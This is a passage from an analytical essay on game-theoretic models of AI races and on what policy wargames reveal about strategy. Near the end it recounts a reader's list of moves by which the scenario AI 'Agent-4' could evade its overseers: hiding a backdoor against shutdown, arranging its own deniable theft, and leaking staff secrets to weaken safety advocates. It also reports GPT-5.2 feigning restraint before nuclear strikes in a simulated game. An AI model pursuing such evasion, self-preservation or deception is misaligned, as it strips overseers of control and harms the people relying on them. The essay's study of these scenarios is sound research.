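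Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

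Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the model's scale). Their formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

This model can represent a credible guarantee for the loser without changes, because the guarantee lowers W. With W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so the guarantee would turn a race into a trust dilemma for states that put the harm from catastrophe at, say, 1.2. When one state is ahead, the model also allows a case in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

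The model uses one value of C for both states. In the "Optimal China" run of the AI Futures exercise, China feared catastrophe and the United States did not, so modeling that run would require two values. Roussel and colleagues list such differences in belief among the extensions they would like to see.

### Moves that make the race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which either merging rivals or revealing secrets can do harm.

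Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, their enmity is 1, and each knows only its own capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. Suppose instead that a leak reveals both capabilities before the teams choose. The stronger team learns that it leads by only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the same leak would have revealed a lead of 1.2, and the stronger team could have taken full precautions. A whistleblower who knows only one company's secrets can't tell whether a leak will raise or lower the risk.

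When nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. A merger that halves the number of teams therefore lowers the risk only if enmity less than doubles. With µ = 1, four companies with an enmity of 0.4 face a 37.5% chance of disaster. If they merge into two national projects and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. If enmity rises to 1 because the projects now belong to rival states, the risk rises to 50%.

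The formula draws a merged team's capability at random, like any other team's, so it leaves out the benefit of pooling research, which was often why players in Intelligence Rising merged. A modeller could give the merged team a better draw, but would have to decide how much better.

### The case for a small model

These examples also support the modeller's side of the argument, because each changes one or two numbers and a reader can see why the merger backfired. In an exercise, the same merger might take place between an election and a cyberattack, and nobody could say which of the three caused the bad ending. Armstrong and colleagues knew their simple model left out a great deal but considered it "enough to gain useful insights". Roussel and colleagues warn that extra detail can make a model harder to follow and less widely applicable.

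Many improvised moves fit an existing parameter. A merger lowers n, the number of competitors. A guarantee for the loser lowers enmity or the winner's advantage, and a theft that everyone knows about narrows the lead. Adding competitors can be just as simple. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) starts from a repeated race between two companies, in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. To extend the race to any number of companies, it changes only the payoff from each round and keeps the length of the race, the division of the prize and the formula for risk.

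A coalition of middle powers that punishes racers without racing itself needs a different set of actions from the competing teams. If a modeller represented it by raising n, the number of teams, the model would treat its members as extra teams cutting corners to win, and the modeller would usually conclude that the coalition made the race more dangerous. A modeller who uses the penalty p instead can leave the coalition out as a player, but must then assume that it will always punish.

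The modeller's reply is harder to defend on the question of what rivals know about each other, because a richer model can reverse a simple model's result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their speed and can respond to what they see each other do. If progress stays hidden for six months and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Revealing progress earlier shrinks that lead.

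In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide how much risk to take but not to punish anyone. A leak late in a race, when there is no time to respond, resembles this model, while a leak early enough for rivals to slow down or retaliate is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong and colleagues' model has a parameter for information, but using it to represent an early leak would give misleading advice.

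### Race models that include more of the moves

Fudenberg and Koh's model also has a natural place for shared safety research. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. When the hazard λ is constant, the results depend on two cutoffs:

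- Below (1 − g)(α − β), mutual racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and a permanent race isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms might race or hold back. If shared research raises g to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and the permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. Firms in the model can't choose g, so the model shows the value of a safety agreement but not whether they would reach one. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

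When an agreement is a pause, a model of it also has to account for timing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can decline to join an agreement, pay to monitor each other and secretly resume work. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After 24 months, catching up takes only 5.74 months, which leaves the other country less time to respond. Monitoring therefore has to intensify, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and matched safety research extends it to 25.5 months. Both are well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A".

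Several of the improvised moves fit into this game. In the example, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month, and steady theft would raise that rate. A single theft of a finished model would need to be added as a separate event, because it closes the gap overnight. An embargo on chips should slow the clock by limiting the growth of computing power. This gives a coalition of middle powers a use that the exercises didn't test. Its embargo may be too slow to affect a nine-month race, but it could help sustain a pause that lasts for years.

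*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models faster detection as lowering the first defector's chance of winning the race. Complying is worth 1. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If slow detection gives the first defector an 80% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28, and the agreement fails. If fast detection cuts that chance to 50%, defecting is worth 0.8 and the agreement holds. Inspections that detect defection sooner therefore deter it even though nobody punishes the defector.

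*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models side deals. Any two players can make a deal that raises the value of both their projects, but they have to pay to find each other. If two projects are worth 10 and 6 and the deal adds 20% to their combined value, each player gains 1.6 before that cost. In an exercise, everybody sits in the same room, so the cost is close to zero and side deals may be easier than in reality. Players in the model deploy once a project's value passes a threshold, so a deal could also bring deployment closer unless it raised the threshold too.

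Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between laboratories in one country. Three laboratories race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen this stage to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. If only one laboratory slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. These figures depend on inputs that Gan assumed or took from the AI Futures Project, so the contrast between the cases is more useful than the percentages.

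The model also suggests that the White House accord of September 2026 may not slow anyone down. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Even requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with technology companies almost always racing when all research was public. The results may differ because a published breakthrough in the exercise gives each company a chance to take the next step first, whereas in Gan's ideal case the next step is also published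 immediately. Gan accepts that real releases are late and incomplete. A leak is even further from the ideal, since it reveals only one laboratory's work, and only once.

### Moves that need a new game

Some moves don't fit models that leave out the order of events. To show how a state could reassure a rival that it won't abuse a victory, a model needs a rival that is uncertain about the state's intentions, sees some evidence and then decides whether to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this sequence as a game. A state on its way to a decisive advantage first sends a signal of restraint. Its rival then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the leading state gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The payoff from exploiting it depends partly on the signal the state sent, so a signal can help reassure the rival by making betrayal less rewarding.

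No single number in the two-state table could represent this sequence. But the game adapts older models by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, so the move was already part of game theory, although simple race models lacked it.

Modeling whether nationalization will succeed requires a new game. Lowering n describes the world after a takeover, but before then the company may sue, offer a partnership or hide its research. Including these responses requires a contest inside each country as well as one between countries. Roussel and colleagues call these nested games and leave them for later work, noting that a government facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Leaks by employees also require a new game, because a model that treats a company as one player doesn't include individual employees.

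The AI player in the AI Futures exercise is the hardest to reduce to a parameter. A race model can include a probability of losing control of an AI, but the AI advisers in "Optimal China" influenced people during the race. To represent them, a modeller would have to give them their own aims, actions and information.

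## How much of the strategy space the exercises reveal

A modeller can add a move to a race model only after somebody has thought of it. Players in the exercises have invented many moves, and it would help to know how many more would appear if people kept playing. That number depends heavily on whether one counts combinations of moves or kinds of move.

In a made-up version of Intelligence Rising with 20 kinds of action, a team that picks two different kinds each turn has 190 possible pairs, so four teams have 190⁴, or about 1.3 billion, possible combinations per turn. If the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied had lasted five turns each, they would have covered 215 turns, or about one in six million of those combinations. By this count, the exercises have explored almost none of the strategy space and will never explore much of it.

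Most of the combinations hardly differ, though. When two governments are close to war, it matters little whether Tencent spends the turn on scholarships or on a recruitment drive. The exercises reveal much more of the strategy space if we count kinds of move instead. If the teams chose among the 20 kinds at random, a single five-turn game would on average include all but two or three of them, and a second game would usually include the rest.

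The games were more varied than the facilitators' twelve clusters of recurring patterns suggest, because the clusters aren't kinds of move. One is about the disruption that American elections cause, and another is about companies siding with their own governments. The cluster on accumulating resources contains several different moves, including Alphabet opening research centres in Europe and Africa, China investing in chip manufacturing and Tencent creating university scholarships. The number of clusters also depends on how the facilitators chose to sort the games, and someone else could have ended up with eight or forty.

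Counting kinds of strategy can also hide invention, because players can combine familiar moves in new ways. In the Singapore Agreement game, China combined two ordinary moves by signing a treaty that held back the other teams' AI research and building up its own cyber power, which the treaty didn't cover.

Players make some moves less often than others, so a set of 43 games can miss the rare ones. A move that players make in one game out of 20 has an 11% chance of never appearing in 43 games, and a move that they make in one game out of 100 has a 65% chance.

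### Estimating what nobody has tried yet

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what it missed. Alan Turing worked out the basic method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

The Good-Turing estimate says that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

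(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

The share of recorded moves whose kind appears only once shows roughly how often new kinds are still turning up. These are exactly the moves that would have looked new to someone who had seen all the others in the record.

Suppose facilitators have written down 200 moves. Thirty kinds appear once, 15 kinds appear twice, and the other 140 moves belong to 20 kinds that appear more often. The chance that the next move is of a new kind is then about 30/200, or 15%.

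That figure doesn't say how many kinds are missing, since 15% could be the combined chance of a few kinds or of thousands. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound. If a rare kind appears λ times on average in a record of this length, its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. If all the rare kinds were equally common, the number of unseen kinds would therefore be

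(kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice).

If some kinds of strategy are rarer than others, more remain unseen than the formula estimates, so its result is a minimum. In the example, the minimum is 30²/(2 × 15), or 30 unseen kinds.

The record would then contain 65 of at least 95 kinds of move, or at most about two thirds, but those 65 would cover about 85% of the moves that players are likely to make next. In a game with 40 moves, a government that had prepared for every kind in the record would still face about six moves for which it had not prepared.

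These numbers depend heavily on how the moves are sorted. If the person sorting them treats bribing a foreign researcher and bribing a foreign official as one kind, two kinds seen once become one kind seen twice. Ten such mergers would leave 10 kinds seen once and 25 seen twice. The chance of a new kind would fall from 15% to 5%, and the minimum number of unseen kinds from 30 to 2, although the players had done the same things. The sorting rule therefore has to be fixed before anyone looks at the moves.

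The method also assumes that moves are independent draws, but players copy one another and repeat whatever worked last turn. Counting games instead of moves partly corrects for this. The number of kinds of move that occurred in only one game, divided by the number of games, estimates how many new kinds the next game will add. If 43 games had produced 30 such kinds, the estimate would be about 0.7. The estimate applies only if the next game has similar players, roles and rules.

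### Why the published records can't support an estimate

Nobody has published the counts needed for either version. The surviving forms from 17 games of Intelligence Rising contain ratings for eleven themes fixed in advance, so the ratings can't capture any other theme. The forms' accounts of key events might, but a facilitator summarizing several hours of play will leave out many small or failed moves.

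The study's focus on what recurred was a sensible way to find lessons for policymakers, but it leaves out the moves that happened only once, which are needed to estimate how much of the strategy space the exercises reveal.

Avin and colleagues published a list of 21 topics that each came up in at least one of the early, unstructured games, and they acknowledge that it is incomplete. Some of the topics, such as religion, social robots and new social movements, have no counterpart among the twelve later clusters. Those clusters include only what came up repeatedly, so the difference does not show that the structured rules made players less imaginative.

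In one early game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, social services such as a universal basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Without a full record of those early games, nobody can tell whether the Mars plan was one of many such oddities or the only one.

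Collecting better data would take fairly little work. With two policy actions per team per turn, 43 five-turn games would contain about 1,720 policy actions. The online version runs mainly on shared slides and a chat service, so players presumably typed many of them. Two people could sort the actions separately under the same rule, and their disagreements would show how much the estimate depended on how each person labeled the actions.

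Anyone counting the strategies that players invent should note who first suggested each move. In the Singapore Agreement game, for example, a remark by the facilitator prompted China's open attack on Alphabet. A count that credited every such move to the players would include some of the facilitators' ideas.

### What players failed to invent

Players also sometimes failed to come up with new ideas when they needed them. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the government teams that struggled to think of effective regulation mostly pursued national advantage or dealt with harm from AI products that companies had already released. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued radically transformative AI or large-scale job automation. Most players also showed little awareness that early policies would limit their later choices.

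The facilitators conclude that governments need outside experts early. That may be right, but elections often use up a government team's few actions, so some teams that seemed short of ideas may have had ideas they couldn't act on. Facilitators could check this by asking each team after the game what else it had considered.

Players also frequently objected to the idea that a single company could become rich enough to gain a lasting strategic advantage. The facilitators aren't sure whether this reflected good judgement about markets or difficulty imagining extremes, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Either way, players who consider an outcome impossible won't look for moves to prevent it.

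The failure to delay deployment is different, because the facilitator nearly always offered that option, so players didn't have to invent it. No team took it, which is fairly strong evidence that delays over imminent safety concerns are rare under these rules, though not that they never happen. If 7% of teams would delay, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no delay in 40 games.

The timing may explain much of it. A team usually gets the offer near the end of the session, when a rival may be about to deploy and waiting does not win the game. Some games did include a pause at an earlier stage, but having the option did not make players choose it. Avin and colleagues had already noticed that players in almost all of their early structured games kept pursuing more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilizing.

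The AI Futures Project has acknowledged a possible failure of imagination among its players. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee learns that Agent-4, the leading company's AI, is working against its developers, and the committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. A reader asked why Agent-4 let this happen, since it handled the company's cybersecurity and could probably have anticipated the discovery.

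The reader suggested three things it could have done first:

- hide a way back into the company's network in case the humans shut it down
- let a competitor steal it, in a way that it could deny
- weaken its opponents by leaking the wrongdoings of committee members and safety-minded staff, or by giving better advice to the faction that wanted to go faster

One of the story's writers called a reader's objection the best so far. He thought the strategies it raised were plausible, though possibly riskier than the reader believed. He said none of them had happened in the group's exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

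The reader had an advantage over the players, because it is easier to find a gap in a finished story than to invent a plan in a 30-minute round. But the example is still worrying. A human playing the role of a very capable AI has to find moves for a system that is supposed to be much better at finding them, so the exercises probably reveal less of the AI's strategies than of any other party's.

### How the format shapes invention

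Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification of policy games by purpose. Some explore how a problem works, some compare behaviour under different conditions, and some evaluate players against a standard. "Innovation games" are meant to find new options. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, so any new strategies it produces are a by-product.

In a game designed to discover new strategies, the facilitator might instead return several groups to the same point in a scenario and ask each for a move that no earlier group had tried. This would uncover more strategies, but it would be a poor way to teach what a race feels like because the players would keep leaving the story.

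The limit on actions restricts which ideas facilitators see. A team that thinks of ten moves but has two actions will show only a fifth of its ideas. These are probably the safer ones, because the team fears wasting half its turn on an unusual plan when a familiar one is available.

Offering players more choices doesn't necessarily reveal more strategies, because a long list of options can leave them with less attention for moves that aren't on it. Avin and colleagues saw that as technologies multiplied in the early structured game, the number of research options could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. A few players did better by going "around" the research rules and proposing new products or organizations.

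The instructions for the unstructured games encouraged the opposite, suggesting that about one action in ten should be unlikely. This helps with exploration but distorts any estimate of what remains undiscovered. Suppose players made 20 of the 200 moves in the earlier example only because of this instruction, and each was the only one of its kind. Without them, 10 kinds would have appeared once in 180 moves, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be about 6% instead of 15%.

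The strategies that emerge also depend on who plays. Players with a technical background concentrated on capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. Most players were young, well educated, fairly affluent, and from Europe or North America. A 44th game with similar people would probably add less than a game with trade negotiators, union officials or Chinese engineers. The unstructured games had a wider range of roles, including advocacy groups, health ministries and the United Nations. Each role has its own problems to solve, so the later choice of four teams, which left out the minor roles, probably removed some kinds of move.

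The facilitators attribute the greater creativity of in-person games to debate between teammates, which a player without teammates misses. Still, the Singapore Agreement game, played online with three one-person teams, produced some of the most inventive play on record.

In RAND's Day After exercises, the players start from courses of action that their staffs present. Real officials often work this way, so the format realistically tests how such a group would decide. The players can still reject or change these options, but the designers came up with the initial set.

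People tend to stay close to the options in front of them. If six groups choose from the same four courses of action, the runs reveal much about what those groups prefer but little about what else they could have done. Each group also has to agree on advice to the president, which presumably eliminates some odd proposals before anyone develops them.

RAND could measure this effect by showing half of the groups the staff's options at the start and having the other half first spend 20 minutes listing their own. If the second half regularly recommended something the staff had left out, the options paper would be narrowing the discussion. If they listed the same options, that would be evidence that the designers had covered what people in those jobs are likely to consider.

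### AI players with and without a menu

Human games are slow and expensive, while AI systems can play hundreds in a few hours. In principle, AI players could produce the long records needed to estimate unseen moves. Early results show that a game's design can restrict AI players too.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, and the two didn't have to match. They chose from a menu of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions or withdrawals.

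No model chose any of the eight concessions. In about 650 choices, the mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. If each choice had even a 1% chance of being a concession, at least one would almost certainly have appeared. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than capitulation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The rules provide another explanation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Models could stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, but no ceasefire could end the game, and a model that proposed one would lose territory if its opponent did anything more aggressive.

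The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the leader learned that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that only the side with more territory after 15 turns would get anything. The absence of concessions under these rules is weak evidence about what the same models would do if they could gain something by conceding.

The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the game escalated to threats against major cities. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75% of its games when there was one, though Payne notes that the scenarios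 also differed in other ways.

A fixed menu also leaves room for new strategies that unfold over several turns. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Every action it chose was on the menu, but Gemini had expected a conventional attack. Payne isn't sure that GPT-5.2 planned the deception, though its moves did mislead Gemini.

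A reply in the defence and strategy outlet War on the Rocks describes games with different rules. AI players again ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute, but they could make free-form moves and set their own aims. In the first version, the states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Red then received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided even the demonstrations. Finally, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

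The writers had only a few runs of each version. They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may produce escalation, but they say plainly that they can't tell. Their games differed from Payne's both in having free-form moves and in having no set goals, and they don't know which difference mattered. Laying out the results shows what is missing:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
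|---|---|---|
| **Menu** | Not tested | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| **Free-form moves** | War on the Rocks: no war | War on the Rocks: nuclear use |

The bottom row suggests that a goal can lead to nuclear use even when players can do anything they can describe. If so, free-form moves alone don't protect against escalation. Testing whether a menu encourages escalation by itself would require running the missing version with the same models and border dispute as in the other three. The top right cell also fits its category only loosely, because Payne's scenarios spelled out what each state could lose, but he writes that the code never made a leader's ultimate objective explicit.

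Scoring can steer AI players in a similar way. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game for two AI models. The game's instructions name nuclear and military victory in the first sentence and mention peace only as a way to "force a draw", and the paper acknowledges that this wording plausibly affected the results. The points also favour fighting, because a win earns 3, a draw 1, and a loss or mutual destruction nothing. A player that never makes peace may therefore have understood the scoring. Two evenly matched players who always fight to a decision average 1.5 points each, so peace is better for them only if the risk of mutual destruction is above one third.

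AI players may also be less inventive than their speed suggests. *LLMsPark* (2025), which tested models on a range of strategic games, found that many relied too much on known strategies instead of exploring new ones. Newer models may do better, but running many games does not guarantee varied strategies. The War on the Rocks article compares repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

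The same applies to the Good-Turing estimate. If one model plays 1,000 games and stops producing new kinds of move, the estimate will fall close to zero, but only for that model under those rules. A different model, or a person, might find a new move on the first turn. AI players could be more useful for checking a human list, by proposing moves that people then judge, than for showing that the list is complete.

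### Moves that would never occur to a player

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence and designed crisis games, remarked that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. This is a good argument for exercises, since a move that would never occur to one player may be obvious to another. Avin and colleagues cite experiments that support it. People who tried to predict decisions in a conflict by imagining themselves in someone else's position did very badly, while groups who acted out the roles and responded to each other came much closer to the real decisions.

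Schelling's point applies to the whole group as well. If an idea would never occur to any of the players, the designers or the facilitator, the exercise can't produce it, and nobody will notice it is missing.

Game theorists have tried to model this problem using games with unawareness. In an ordinary game, a player may be uncertain about what a rival will do but can assign a probability to every possible action. An unaware player hasn't thought of some actions, so it can't assign them any probability. The modeller writes down the full game and, for each player, the smaller game that player believes it is playing. When somebody makes a move outside a player's smaller game, that player has to revise its picture of the whole contest.

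The two-state race can show how unawareness hurts a player. A chooses first and B responds. A expects B to race whatever A does, so it expects a payoff of 2 from racing and 1 from holding back, and it races. But A doesn't know that B can also sabotage a rival that races. Sabotage leaves A with 0.5 and gives B 2.5, more than the 2 B would get by racing. If A held back, B would have nothing to sabotage and would race, leaving A with 1. A reasoned correctly about the game it thought it was playing, but it gets 0.5 when it could have had 1 by holding back.

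The modeller has to know about sabotage to write this down. The theory can describe a player overlooking a move only if the modeller has thought of that move. A version by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo partly solves this problem by letting players suspect that they are missing something. It represents the missing part as a placeholder move whose details the players don't know.

An estimate of unseen moves could provide a probability for that placeholder. Suppose A has never heard of sabotage but thinks there is a 15% chance that B will respond to racing with something A hasn't thought of. Racing is worth 0.85 × 2 + 0.15x, where x is A's payoff from that surprise. Since holding back is worth 1, A will still race unless it expects x to be below about −4.7, far worse than anything in the table. So a general allowance for surprises doesn't change A's decision, but a single session in which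 B sabotages the leader would give A a specific reason to hold back.
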